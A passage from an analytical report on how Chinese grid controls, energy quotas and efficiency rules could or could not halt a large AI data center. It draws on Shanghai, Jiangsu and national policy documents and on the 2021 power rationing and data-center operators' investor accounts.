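| Shenzhen, load under the management system | 4.8 GW | 20% | minimum requirement |
| Shanghai, remote-cut reserve for summer 2025 | 3.7 GW | 9% | plan |
| Shanghai, demand-response platform | 6.25 GW | 15% | registered volunteers |
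| Shanghai, virtual power plants | 2.61 GW | 6% | registered volunteers |
| Shanghai, largest call of 2025 | 1.16 GW | 2.8% | measured result |

A 100 MW data center is tiny compared with any of these totals. Halting it depends much more on whether the site has a working terminal and which of its circuits the terminal can open.

### Drills and real calls

The largest measured result in the table comes from 14 August 2025, when State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary called on 47 virtual power plant operators at once. They cut load by up to 1.1627 GW, the first time a call in the city had passed 1 GW. Some participants earned 6 yuan per kilowatt-hour for responding fast, according to Shanghai's Songjiang district in *上海：虚拟电厂正成为保障电网稳定的“隐形电厂”* (2025).

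On the evening of 20 August the city asked its virtual power plants for about 500 MW over two hours. One operator, Chint New Energy, divided its share among 17 customers, and its staff confirmed the arrangements by hand. Chint had signed up more than 100 MW of equipment, but less than 40 MW of it was adjustable, and the company could deliver at most 15 to 20 MW in a single call. If other operators are similar, registered capacity greatly overstates what a call would produce.

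The calls also save very little energy. Shanghai's commission counts 81 in 2025, which together saved 6.5 GWh, less than a 100 MW data center uses in three days. The system reduces peak demand on hot evenings, which is very different from keeping a site without power for weeks.

Data centers take part in Shanghai's calls, but the commission lists their contribution as "data centers (diesel generators)", so a successful call may not have slowed any servers. The northern Hebei call of August 2026 is closer to what a halt would need, but those data centers also volunteered.

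Batteries respond to dispatch orders far more completely than customers do. On the evening of 6 July 2025, Jiangsu's control center ordered 93 storage stations to discharge together, and they delivered 7.14 GW out of a possible 7.25 GW, according to *江苏“超级充电宝”大显身手，刷新全国纪录* (2025), a report from the province's grid company. The communications can clearly handle a simultaneous order to many sites, but storage stations, unlike data centers, are built to follow such orders.

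Drills provide less evidence than their frequency suggests. Shenzhen holds at least two drills a year, but its plan allows tabletop exercises, in which nobody has to switch anything off. Jiangsu proposes one live drill each summer and one each winter, and would pay firms that perform well. Users under direct control pass the initial test if they deliver 90% to 120% of the target, while firms that control their own load pass at 80% to 120%.

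The volunteers are also a selected group. Jiangsu's draft expects the self-controlled load to come mainly from steel, cement and metal-products firms that can interrupt production quickly. *Unlocking Demand-Side Flexibility in China*, by the American clean-energy research group RMI, estimates that flexible industrial demand could lower China's annual peak by 3% to 10%, and that seven major industries could each reduce their load by more than 20%. A cement mill can move its grinding to the night, but an AI developer racing a competitor has less reason to accept the payment. None of these calls tested what happens when a data center refuses.

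### Why a campus is easier to isolate than a server room

A grid company can cut off a large campus at the substation without the customer's help. The campus normally has two or more feeders, the high-voltage lines from the substation, so that one can take over if another fails. The dispatcher has to open the breakers on all of them. If the feeders serve nobody else, the chance that a grid company could carry out a clear order to do this is probably well above 95%.

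The terminal on the premises is a weaker tool for this purpose. To avoid fires, injuries and ruined equipment, Shaanxi's draft advises against wiring the terminal's trip circuit to the main incoming supply and requires installers to leave out safety loads such as lighting and lifts. In a data center wired this way, a remote command might switch off some of the cooling or one hall while the rest of the site kept running. Disconnecting the whole site would still require opening the breakers at the substation.

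Shaanxi's draft would also forbid users to remove the trip circuit or move load away from it. Operators own the switchgear and could try this anyway, so the draft provides for regular inspections and tests. Neither method works against a breaker in the grid company's own substation.

A server room inside an office block is much harder to cut off separately. The landlord may be the grid company's only customer in the building, with the AI firm paying for electricity through its rent. If the grid company opened the building's breaker, it would also stop the lifts and cut off every other tenant. To cut off only the servers, someone would have to enter the building, find their circuit and switch it off, probably with help from the landlord's electrician.

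The surveys that grid companies use to plan cuts reflect the same problem. *电力用户负荷资源排查技术导则* (2025), a draft guideline from the China Electrotechnical Society, proposes a national template for them. Surveyors would draw each customer's circuits, photograph its distribution room, and record each breaker's type and whether it opens remotely. They would mark any circuit carrying safety load as non-adjustable, so a circuit that fed both the servers and the fire pumps would drop off the list of circuits to cut.

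Under the draft guideline, though, surveyors should not count a firm's main production load as safety load, which would make it harder for a data center operator to protect its servers by classifying them that way. The draft has no legal force of its own, and local definitions of safety load, such as Panjin's, are broader.

Servers in telecom exchanges may share power equipment with the machines that carry telephone and internet traffic, and the national rules give telecommunications priority. An official who wanted to stop an AI job in an exchange would do better to order the telecom operator to shut down the servers running it than to cut the power.

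Remote control in office buildings mostly applies to air conditioning. Shanghai's 2026 notice on air conditioning sets a target of 0.65 GW of adjustable cooling in offices, shopping centers, hotels and public buildings. This program would barely affect a server room with its own cooling units. If the room relied on the building's central system, it might overheat, but the surrounding offices might too.

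### What a meter can reveal

Shanghai's smart meters cover every customer and take readings every 15 minutes, and the company collects 99.98% of them. Jiangsu's draft requires a measurement every minute from directly controlled equipment. A grid company can use such data to see how much power a site draws, how fast its demand is growing and whether it has obeyed an order to cut. A new site that draws 80 MW day and night is unlikely to be an office, and the customer file gives its industry, address and contracted capacity.

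The meter readings do not show what the chips are computing. A meter at the site boundary measures the combined load of the servers, cooling and electrical losses, so a rise on a hot afternoon may come from the chillers. Training often keeps chips busy around the clock, but a popular chatbot, a scientific simulation or a large batch of video processing can do the same, and many sites run several of these workloads at once.

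Training has a distinctive pattern of power use. Thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so their power draw can rise and fall together within seconds. A reading every 15 minutes shows only the average, so a site that draws 100 MW for 10 minutes and nothing for 5 produces the same reading as one that draws a steady 67 MW. Much faster sensors might detect the pattern, but the site's batteries could smooth it out, and other synchronized jobs could produce a similar one.

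The survey template has no field for the type of computing either. Surveyors could enter "AI training" in the spaces for production processes and equipment, but they would be relying on the owner's word. To check the entry, an inspector would need records from inside the data center, such as the job scheduler's logs of which chips ran which program and when.

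## Energy quotas as a control on data centers

Chinese officials use annual energy totals to decide which new projects may go ahead. Under the dual control policy, a new data center has to fit within its province's energy targets. This gives officials strong control over planned data centers but much weaker control over those already running.

### From the national target to a single project

The NDRC set out the chain in *完善能源消费强度和总量双控制度方案* (2021), which CGTN's *China says to firmly control energy-hungry and high-emission projects* (2021) reported that September. It works roughly like this:

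1. The central government sets a binding five-year target for reducing energy use per unit of GDP (energy intensity) and a looser one for total energy use, then divides both among the provinces. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, had to cut its intensity by 14% between 2020 and 2025 under its own *重庆市“十四五”节能减排综合工作实施方案* (2022).
2. Each province sets yearly targets, gives its cities their shares and draws up an energy budget. Homes, modern services, high-tech industry and advanced manufacturing come first.
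3. A developer applies for an energy-saving review (节能审查). Officials check how much energy the project will use, how efficiently it will use it, and whether the local targets leave room.
4. If the project passes, the approved amount becomes its energy quota.
5. Inspectors later compare the running site with its approval and with the official efficiency limits.
6. A firm that falls short may have to upgrade its equipment, pay more for power or stop.

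A province that misses its intensity target gets public criticism and a deadline to improve. The results also go to the department that assesses the province's leaders, and officials who fall far behind can face disciplinary action. This pressure helps explain why some local governments closed factories in 2021 to meet their targets.

The 2021 plan gives Beijing several ways to accommodate a project it favors. The central government reserves part of the national energy quota for major projects. If the Party's Central Committee and the State Council have approved a project, Beijing can leave out its energy use when assessing the province. A province that cuts its energy intensity by more than the minimum can be exempted from the check on its total energy use, and one that runs short can buy spare quota from another. An AI campus with strong central backing would therefore probably get the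 energy it needs even in a province with no spare quota.

The review is the main barrier for everyone else. National rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 require private companies to obtain a favorable opinion before starting construction, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Government-funded projects need one earlier, before they submit their feasibility reports. Inner Mongolia's implementing rules and a draft from the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform also bar finished projects from operating without a valid review.

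Both also cover expansions and technical upgrades, so an operator would probably need a new review to double a site's load, but would not need one to start another training run on the same machines.

### A 100 MW data center in a small city

Energy intensity is a simple ratio:

Energy intensity = total energy use ÷ GDP

Chinese statisticians measure energy in tonnes of coal equivalent. One tonne has the energy content of about 8,140 kWh. A data center that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 million kWh, or about 108,000 tonnes.

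Suppose a small city has a GDP of 60 billion yuan and uses energy equivalent to 3 million tonnes of standard coal a year. Its economy then grows by 5%, its existing users consume no more energy than before, and its target is to cut energy intensity (energy use per unit of GDP) by 3%. A 100 MW data center opens and rents its halls to an AI company registered elsewhere, so the data center adds only 0.5 billion yuan to the city's GDP.

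| | Previous year | Next year, no data center | Next year, with data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use (tonnes of coal equivalent) | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,108,000 |
| GDP (billion yuan) | 60.0 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Energy intensity (tonnes per 10,000 yuan) | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.489 |
| Change in intensity | | −4.8% | −2.1% |

The data center would make the city miss a target it would otherwise beat comfortably. For the city to meet the target, the data center would have to add about 1.1 billion yuan to local GDP, or more if any other firm in the city used more energy. It might do so if the AI company booked its revenue in the city.

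The effect can be larger than in this example. Some official figures count the coal burned to generate the electricity, about 0.3 kg per kWh, rather than the energy in the electricity. The same data center then adds about 263,000 tonnes, and the city's intensity rises by nearly 3% (assuming the other 3 million tonnes stay the same). Some small cities also have far more than 100 MW of computing. In Zhongwei, a hub city in Ningxia, existing and planned data centers will need about 2.29 billion kWh a year, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). This is an average load of 261 MW.

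A province can absorb such a site more easily than a city can. Inner Mongolia's draft measures for 2021, *关于确保完成“十四五”能耗双控目标任务若干保障措施*, limited the region's growth in energy use that year to about 5 million tonnes and called for a 3% cut in energy intensity. One 100 MW data center would have taken about 2% of that growth, and a 1 GW campus more than a fifth. If the region had split the allowance evenly among its 12 cities and leagues, the 100 MW data center would have used about a quarter of one city's share. A mayor may therefore have good reason to refuse a data center that the province could easily accept.

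### Shanghai's quotas for named data centers

Shanghai has applied this system to computing more explicitly than most places. In April 2021, two city commissions invited proposals for new data centers totaling about 30,000 standard racks, under *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021). A standard rack holds 6 kW of computing equipment, so the batch came to about 180 MW, excluding cooling. Any new project with more than 600 kW of racks had to go through the city's selection process.

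In return for energy, the city required each project to bring in at least 200,000 yuan a year per kilowatt, counting both its own output and the revenue of the business it supported, and at least 10,000 yuan in tax. An 18 MW site would need 3.6 billion yuan in revenue and 180 million yuan in tax a year. Under the notice, data centers for AI, finance and smart manufacturing, among others, had priority. Districts had to prevent speculation in quotas, and data centers could not take over the allowances of closed factories.

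The results came out in July, in *关于支持新建数据中心项目用能指标的通知* (2021). The city granted energy to ten projects, each with 3,000 racks and 18 MW, and published their names and addresses. The projects included an Alibaba Cloud center in Jinshan district and the second phase of a Tencent AI supercomputing center in Songjiang. Three thousand racks was also the normal minimum in the April notice, so the city may have chosen to ration its 180 MW in equal shares. Each share could power roughly 10,000 recent AI chips.

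The winners had four months to apply for the energy-saving review and prepare to build, six months to start construction, and two years to begin operating. If they missed a deadline, the city could take the quota back. Winners also could not change a project's owner, address or shareholders until five years after it opened, which made quotas hard to trade.

A company that wanted 100 MW for a single training cluster could not have gotten it from one of these grants. It would have had to split the work among several sites or build elsewhere. So quotas can limit the size of a training run as well as the number of data centers, at least in crowded cities, but they do little to stop the same company from building a larger cluster in the west.

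The April notice also used network access as a sanction. Telecom operators could connect a data center only if it had its permits and had passed the energy review and final inspection. A data center with power but no network connection is of little use to a cloud company. But a training run that already had its data on site could continue without a connection, so this sanction, too, works best before a site opens.

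### Efficiency ceilings and dearer power

Alongside quotas, officials regulate how efficiently a data center uses its power, mostly through ceilings on PUE:

| Rule | Applies to | PUE ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's three-year plan, 2021 | New sites | 1.3 |
| Shanghai, 2021 | New sites | 1.3 |
| Shanghai, 2021 | Rebuilt sites | 1.4 |
| National action plan, 2024 | Average of all sites by the end of 2025 | 1.5 |
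| National action plan, 2024 | New and expanded large sites by the end of 2025 | 1.25 |
| National action plan, 2024 | Projects in the national hubs | 1.2 |

The central government tightened its supervision of data centers in 2021. In July the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put 270 data center operators on a watch list for energy efficiency, according to Trivium China's *Tighter energy supervision on the horizon for data centers* (2021). Later that year the NDRC and other departments told local governments to avoid "blind and disorderly development" of data centers, Data Center Dynamics reported. They also told them not to offer data centers incentives outside the national hubs, in principle. Five departments wanted more than 30% of data center capacity to reach the top efficiency benchmark by 2025, according to 顾阳's *以能效约束推动低碳转型* (2021).

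These rules improved efficiency. According to Yuan, the average PUE fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in the last year of the three-year plan. But a PUE ceiling does not limit computing. If a site may draw 100 MW, its chips and other computing equipment get about 68 MW at a PUE of 1.48 and 83 MW at 1.2. The more efficient site can therefore do roughly a fifth more computing on the same quota, which works against the goal of reducing AI training.

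The ceilings matter more as grounds for rejecting a project or raising its electricity price. Shanghai's 2021 notice gave operators two years to bring inefficient sites up to the city's standard. An operator that missed the deadline could not apply for new projects and had to pay a higher electricity price under the city's rules for outdated industries. The city also planned to put some small, old and inefficient data centers on its list of industries to restrict or phase out. A site on that list could be among the first to lose power in a shortage.

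The 2024 national action plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, takes a similar but more cautious approach. It calls for a study of tiered prices, under which a data center would pay more the further it fell below the efficiency standard. It also calls for cities, in principle, not to plan large new data centers if fewer than half the racks are in use in data centers that have run for more than a year.

However, local governments must speed up the energy review for AI centers in the state's plan for major AI facilities, supply them with more renewable power and make sure they get the energy they need. The strictest national plan for data center energy therefore protects some of the sites that a government worried about AI would most want to control.

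Higher prices are unlikely to stop a frontier developer. A surcharge of 0.1 yuan per kWh would cost a 100 MW site about 88 million yuan a year, which is small next to the cost of tens of thousands of chips. Xinhua cites industry estimates that electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's operating costs, so the surcharge could hurt a company that rents out ordinary server space on a thin margin. But an AI company would lose far more from idle chips than from the surcharge. Pei Shanpeng, a director of the State Power Investment Corporation, says in an AsiaOne report (2026) that operators want to use their GPUs "as quickly and as intensively as possible" because the chips are so expensive.

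### Energy rules and the choice of chips

Beijing has also used energy policy to influence which chips companies buy. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the NDRC had asked firms to use energy-efficient chips in new and expanded data centers. The H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls, reportedly did not qualify. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Sales in China Threatened by Beijing’s New Green Rules* (2025), regulators had privately urged Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent not to buy it.

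The rule had little effect at first. Quartz, also drawing on the Financial Times, reported that officials had not yet enforced the rule strictly, so H20 sales had not suffered. Chinese companies had increased their orders since January. Nvidia was seeking a meeting with the head of the NDRC and had reportedly adjusted the chip to meet the requirements.

When Beijing wanted faster results, it instructed companies directly. In August 2025 authorities sent firms notices discouraging use of Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the internet regulator told companies a month later to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Some of those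 companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

According to two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, by November regulators had ordered state-funded data centers that were less than 30% complete to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

Local governments also used energy policy as a subsidy, cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Il Sole 24 Ore names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and says the subsidies followed complaints from technology companies about the cost of running domestic chips. Tom's Hardware puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan per kWh. At that price, a 100 MW site would pay about 350 million yuan a year, and would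 save the same amount if it received the full 50% discount. All three reports relied on the Financial Times, so they do not confirm the subsidy independently.

The subsidy is hard to reconcile with the efficiency rule. Chinese chips were 30% to 50% less power-efficient than the H20, according to Financial Times figures cited in Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* (2025). A standard that excluded the H20 should also have excluded the Chinese chips, unless it measured something other than computing per watt. Beijing most likely cared more about replacing American chips than about saving energy.

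In this episode, officials were evidently willing to use energy rules for a purpose other than saving energy, so they might also use them against a dangerous AI project. But the efficiency rule seems to have had little effect for months, while the internet regulator told companies to cancel their orders within a week. If Beijing wanted a developer to stop training, it could presumably give a similar instruction without having to find a fault in the developer's energy use.

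### Renewable power and the move to carbon targets

Dual control has become less of an obstacle for data centers that buy renewable power. The 2021 plan already exempted some renewable electricity from the check on a province's total energy use, though not from the intensity target. If a province exceeded its higher target for using renewable electricity, Beijing would not count the amount above the minimum.

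Shanghai's second draft of its local review rules, *上海市固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法*, describes the move from energy targets to carbon targets as a full transition. Officials now assess a project's emissions during the energy-saving review, so a developer still needs only one favorable opinion.

With this change, the mayor in the example could accept the data center that there was reason to refuse under an energy target. If the grid emits about half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kWh, a 100 MW site that uses only ordinary grid power causes about 438,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If 80% of its electricity comes from wind and solar and the city may count that share as carbon-free, the figure falls to about 88,000 tonnes.

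The 2024 action plan required new data centers in the national hubs to get 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. AsiaOne reports a broader goal for renewables to supply 80% of the whole sector's power by 2030, up from 11% in 2023. China Mobile says one of its facilities in Zhongwei already gets over 80% of its electricity from green sources.

Most sites will find it easier to meet the requirement by buying green certificates than by matching their use with renewable power every hour. Ámbito's *China exige energía verde a los centros de datos de IA* reports that operators are to raise their renewable share through green certificates and power trading. Each certificate represents 1,000 kWh of renewable generation, so a 100 MW site would need about 700,000 a year to cover 80% of its use. Its electricity can still come from coal plants on a windless night. A data center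 that fell short could buy more certificates, so the rule gives officials little reason to disconnect it.

Plans for 2026 to 2030 mostly aim to get more power to AI. Four central bodies signed the National Development and Reform Commission's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026) in April 2026 and released it in May. The plan has 29 tasks, and its goals for 2030 include a much better supply of clean energy for AI computing, according to Xinhua's *四部门发文促进人工智能与能源双向赋能* (2026). Trivium China's *Central regulators issue plan to support AI+energy integration* (2026) describes access to large amounts of green power as the plan's central focus.

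Two more plans followed that summer. The five-year plan for a new energy system brought AI's electricity demand into national energy strategy for the first time, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). It also encouraged direct connections to green power, as The News International's *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026) reports. In July, the renewable energy plan required developers to plan new data centers together with wind or solar projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

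The July requirement could slow a developer that has no renewable project to pair with its data center. But on the whole, local officials now have more reason to find energy for AI than to withhold it. Beijing could reverse this, but would have to change the incentives of many local governments that have spent years attracting data centers.

### Inspections of sites that already run

Shanghai's inspections show how slowly the system affects data centers that are already operating. On 13 August 2025 the city's Commission of Economy and Informatization issued *关于组织开展2025年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2025), which selected 15 sites in key industries for special inspection. Ten were data centers, and the rest were a steelworks, three petrochemical firms and a cement plant. Another 77 data centers with more than 800 racks, including a computing center of the AI company SenseTime, had to report whether they met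 the energy limits.

The companies inspected themselves first. The 10 data centers had until 15 September to submit their reports, and the other 77 had until the end of the month. The city's energy conservation center would then review the reports, and the commission would choose which sites to visit. A training run could have continued for at least a month before an inspector arrived, and the inspector would have checked the efficiency of pumps, transformers and cooling.

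Four of the ten companies that won quotas in 2021 had running data centers on the 2025 lists. Lingang Computing was listed with the same project, now split into two parts. So the city follows a project from its quota into operation, and an owner that broke its promises would have reason to worry about its next application. This is a real sanction for a company that wants to keep building in Shanghai, but it does not shut down existing servers.

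Beijing's checks were even lighter. In the last quarter of 2025 the city's development and reform commission inspected the energy-saving reviews of randomly selected projects, including the second phases of two data centers. Officials did both checks online on the same day in December and found no violations.

The clearest threat to a running site comes from Inner Mongolia's 2021 draft, under which high-consumption projects that had started operating without proper approval had to stop. A project that needed no extra energy could reopen after accepting penalties and completing its paperwork, but one that needed more first had to obtain a quota. The draft does not mention data centers by name, but it shows that a province could use a missing approval to stop a working plant. The region's ban on cryptocurrency mining that year showed that it would act against computing.

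None of these documents records officials shutting or shrinking a running AI data center for exceeding its energy quota. This is fairly weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because Shanghai's notice names the sites to inspect without giving results, and local governments may not publish every penalty. A small or badly run site may well have closed under such pressure. A large, efficient data center with all its approvals looks unlikely to be closed over energy use alone. Closing one would also waste very expensive chips that the central government wants local officials to support.

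The quotas did not prevent rapid growth. Data centers' electricity use rose from 82.4 TWh in 2019 to 166 TWh in 2024, according to China Academy of Information and Communications Technology figures cited by Xinhua. Without the quotas, it might have grown faster, and more of it might have been in the east. But because consumption still doubled in five years, the quotas mainly influenced where data centers were built rather than holding back computing as a whole.

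An annual quota also covers a much longer period than a training run. A run that draws 100 MW for 90 days uses 216 million kWh, about a quarter of what the site would use in a year. Officials could halve the site's annual quota, and the developer could still finish the run at full power by switching off other work later in the year. An ordinary quota decision probably has a less than 5% chance of stopping a run within a month. To stop a run that quickly, officials would have to order the site to close immediately, and the quota would be only the legal basis for the order.

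## The shortages of 2021 and 2022: who was cut, and what is recorded of data centers

In September 2021, Chinese provinces cut power to much of their industry, and in August 2022, Sichuan ordered nearly all its factories to stop. In both years, large users lost power within days. The data center operators that described the 2021 cuts to investors kept their servers running, in some places on diesel.

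### Energy targets and coal in 2021

The number of provinces affected depends on the date of the count. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021) cites the news site Jiemian's count of 20 provincial-level regions since the end of August. Peng and Dong (2021), in *Tight coal supply and climate-related control result in wide-spread power outages*, counted 22 by 28 September. A Reuters report that Business Day carried in 2022 put the total for September and October 2021 at more than 27. Goldman Sachs estimated that the outages affected 44% of China's industrial activity, though "affected" could mean anything from a shorter shift to a closed plant.

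Some provinces cut off factories to meet their energy targets. On 17 August the NDRC issued a scorecard on dual control for the first half of the year. According to S&P Global (2021), the NDRC gave red alerts to ten provinces that had missed a target: Guangdong, Jiangsu, Yunnan, Fujian, Shaanxi, Guangxi, Ningxia, Qinghai, Xinjiang and Hubei. They had only four and a half months left in the year to correct this. A province can replace inefficient factories over five years, but to reduce its total energy use by December it has to stop some existing ones.

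According to Carbon Brief's summary, the business magazine Caijing attributed the rationing in Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Yunnan to officials who enforced dual control too zealously. Shi Xunpeng, an energy economist at the University of Technology Sydney, told Carbon Brief that such governments rationed power "even when there is not a shortage". In Jiangsu, factories had electricity for two days and then none for two days, according to local media reports cited by S&P Global.

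Other provinces really were short of electricity. Peng and Dong explain that the price of thermal coal had tripled in a year, while the government kept the price of coal-fired power near a benchmark set when coal was cheap. Power companies in that position lose money on the electricity they sell, so they have reason to generate less. Mines could not make up the coal shortage because new rules forbade them to exceed their approved capacity. Beijing's sanctions on Australian coal, floods in Indonesia and COVID-19 outbreaks in Mongolia reduced imports.

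Twelve provinces gave a lack of coal as the main reason for their cuts. Guangdong also had too little generating capacity, and China Southern put the shortfall at 7 GW, about 5% of the province's peak load. Gas plants made up a fifth of Guangdong's capacity, but their owners would have paid even more for extra gas on the spot market than coal plant owners were paying for coal.

The accounts by Carbon Brief, Peng and Dong and S&P Global give this picture by province:

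| Province | Main cause | Red alert in August | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | Energy targets | Yes, over both targets | Industry supplied two days on, two days off |
| Yunnan | Energy targets | Yes | Industrial rationing |
| Zhejiang | Energy targets | No | Industrial rationing |
| Guangdong | Too little coal and capacity | Yes, over both targets | Factories moved to off-peak hours |
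| Hunan, Anhui | Too little power | No | Factories moved to off-peak hours |
| Liaoning | Coal, lost imports, low wind | No | Industrial rationing, then blackouts in homes |
| Jilin, Heilongjiang | Coal, low wind | No | Blackouts in homes |

The cuts fell hardest on chemicals, steel, non-ferrous metals and building materials, at least in Guangdong and Jiangsu, which together have more than a fifth of the country's industrial capacity. It is less clear how much each industry lost. A factory without its own generators lost half its working days under Jiangsu's schedule. A factory that moved to off-peak hours, as in Guangdong, lost much less output if its staff could work at night.

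### Which cause mattered more

S&P Global argues that the energy curbs triggered a crisis that had been building for months because of expensive coal, low stocks and strong industrial demand, although many people blamed the energy targets alone. Coastal power plants had only about ten days of coal left by then, so in its view almost any extra pressure would have led to cuts.

Where the cuts fell supports S&P's view of the worst outages. Jiemian found that homes were cut off only in the north-east, and none of the three north-eastern provinces had a red alert. But that view is weaker for Jiangsu and Zhejiang, where the reports describe officials stopping factories to improve an annual statistic.

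The two causes are hard to separate completely. S&P Global adds that the NDRC tightened its controls partly because it expected fuel shortages, after a difficult winter the year before. When Jiangsu stopped a steelworks to meet its target, it therefore also saved coal for January. The twelve provinces that blamed coal were explaining their own conduct, and a provincial government would presumably rather blame the coal market than admit it had missed a target. Most likely, two crises overlapped and Guangdong was in both.

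The cuts made for energy targets are a more useful precedent for halting a data center than the cuts made because power was short. A grid without enough power has to cut some customers, but Jiangsu seems to have had a choice, and it still halted paying customers because Beijing had rated it poorly on those targets. However, the province did this to whole industries, under pressure from a target that applied to all of them.

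### The blackouts in the north-east

Liaoning had been rationing industrial power for nearly two weeks before homes there lost power, according to Peng and Dong. The rationing began when imports of coal-fired power from neighboring Inner Mongolia, which was short of power itself, suddenly fell. From 23 to 25 September, the province imposed three more rounds of rationing. S&P Global, citing Chinese media, reported that these were not enough and that the grid company cut supply across 14 cities to keep the network from collapsing.

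People in Liaoning, Jilin and Heilongjiang, which together have nearly 100 million inhabitants, lost power without warning, some repeatedly over several days. Local media also reported outages at hospitals and schools. The priority lists protect homes and hospitals only when the grid company has time to choose whom to cut, and in Liaoning it had no time. A data center on a disconnected line would have switched to its batteries and generators regardless of its legal status.

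Liaoning officials blamed the blackouts of 23 September on a sudden drop in wind power. Peng and Dong doubt this, because wind provided less than 8% of the province's electricity, against 59% from local thermal plants and 15% from imports. But their figures are averages, and wind's share would have been higher on a windy day. The province had no reserve left because it had already lost coal power and imports. A grid in that state can fail when it loses a fairly small source, so the drop in wind may well have triggered the blackouts.

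### Beijing's correction

The NDRC had started to revise dual control before the blackouts. According to Carbon Brief, its plan of 16 September was meant to stop provinces from cutting power to meet their targets. S&P Global saw the plan as extra pressure because it tightened approval and supervision for projects using more than 50,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, a threshold that a data center with an average load of about 46 MW would reach. Both readings can be right, because the plan relaxed the targets for provinces but tightened controls on individual heavy users.

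Correcting the price of electricity was more effective. In late September several provinces let the price of coal-fired power rise 10% above the benchmark, which Peng and Dong thought would reduce the plants' losses only slightly. In October the government required coal plants to sell all their output on the wholesale market and let the price there move within a wider range. It soon rose by 20% in a number of provinces.

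Supply recovered quickly, and in early November the national energy regulator reported that the shortage had eased. By then the cuts had hurt the economy. Growth fell to 4.9% in the third quarter, and *China’s economy is facing a cyclical and policy-induced downturn* (2021), from the Berlin research institute MERICS, lists power shortages among the reasons.

Beijing evidently came to see the power cuts made to meet energy targets as a mistake, so the NDRC banned them in its 2023 Load Management Measures. That makes the cuts a weaker precedent for cutting power as a matter of policy.

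### Data centers in the 2021 rationing

Three large data center operators told investors that November how the rationing had affected them. All three rent space and power to other companies. They were listed in the United States, so analysts could question their managers every quarter.

The clearest figures come from GDS Holdings (2021), whose sites are mostly in and around the largest cities. It spent 19 million yuan on backup power in the third quarter, at about three times the price of grid power. The company did not give the amount of electricity, but its other figures allow an estimate:

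1. Grid power in its main markets cost about 0.65 yuan per kWh, so backup power cost about 1.95 yuan.
2. At that price, 19 million yuan buys about 9.7 million kWh.
3. The company had just agreed to buy renewable certificates for 30 billion kWh, which it described as over seven times its yearly consumption. It therefore used at most 4.3 billion kWh a year, or about 1.07 billion a quarter.
4. Backup power supplied about 0.9% of the quarter's electricity.

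That is enough to run a 20 MW data center for 20 days, or all of the company's sites for about 20 hours. If every site had been on Jiangsu's schedule throughout September, with power for only half the days, backup would have had to supply about 16% of the quarter's electricity. So the rationing reached some of the company's data centers, but overall it was far milder than for Jiangsu's factories. This is partly because of location, since neither Beijing nor Shanghai had a red alert.

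VNET, which had more than 32 data centers, said that those in the affected areas "had to burn diesel", but gave no amount (VNET, 2021, quoting its chief financial officer, Tim Chen). The effect varied by region and even by data center, and it was too small to change the profit margin. Revenue that quarter was 1.56 billion yuan, so an extra cost of 15.6 million yuan would have lowered the margin by one percentage point. The diesel bill was probably well below that. Some of VNET's customers pay for their own power, though, so its sites may have burned more diesel than the margin suggests.

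The chief financial officer of the third operator, Chindata, called the impact "next to zero" in *CD Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021). The officer, Nick Wang, credited the company's choice of regions with plentiful energy. Chindata had 370 MW of computing capacity in service at 15 data centers, many of them in northern China, and its main customer was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The credit agency Fitch also cited the location of the sites when it confirmed the company's rating in late October.

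Of the three, Chindata's sites were most like today's training campuses, so its experience may be the best guide to how those campuses would fare in a similar shortage. But plentiful energy protects data centers less reliably than Wang suggested. Inner Mongolia, one of the western hubs, was itself short of electricity that September, and Ningxia, another, was on the red list.

The operators' accounts rule out a blanket exemption for data centers, because some sites had to burn diesel. None of the three explained why some sites faced limits and others did not. A local official may have put one site on the list and left out another, or a site may have shared a line with factories that the province was cutting. The managers also did not say whether the grid company had ordered reductions or opened breakers, though this makes little difference to a data center as long as its generators start.

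None of the three reported shutting down customers' servers. At GDS Holdings, the power shortage mainly slowed growth. Its customers filled 16,037 square meters of new space in the quarter, a few thousand less than it had expected. Managers blamed a shortage of servers, uncertainty over power and other economic conditions, and the founder, William Huang, said the energy shortage had led many customers to move in more slowly. It's impossible to tell how much of the shortfall came from power alone, but slower growth is consistent with the record of energy quotas.

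Outsiders had expected the companies to be more exposed. The Bamboo Works' *Chindata reports 58.5% revenue growth in Q3, reaffirms full-year guidance* (2021) warned that all three remained vulnerable to government action because they used so much electricity, citing the power cuts and the ban on cryptocurrency mining earlier that year.

### Sichuan in August 2022

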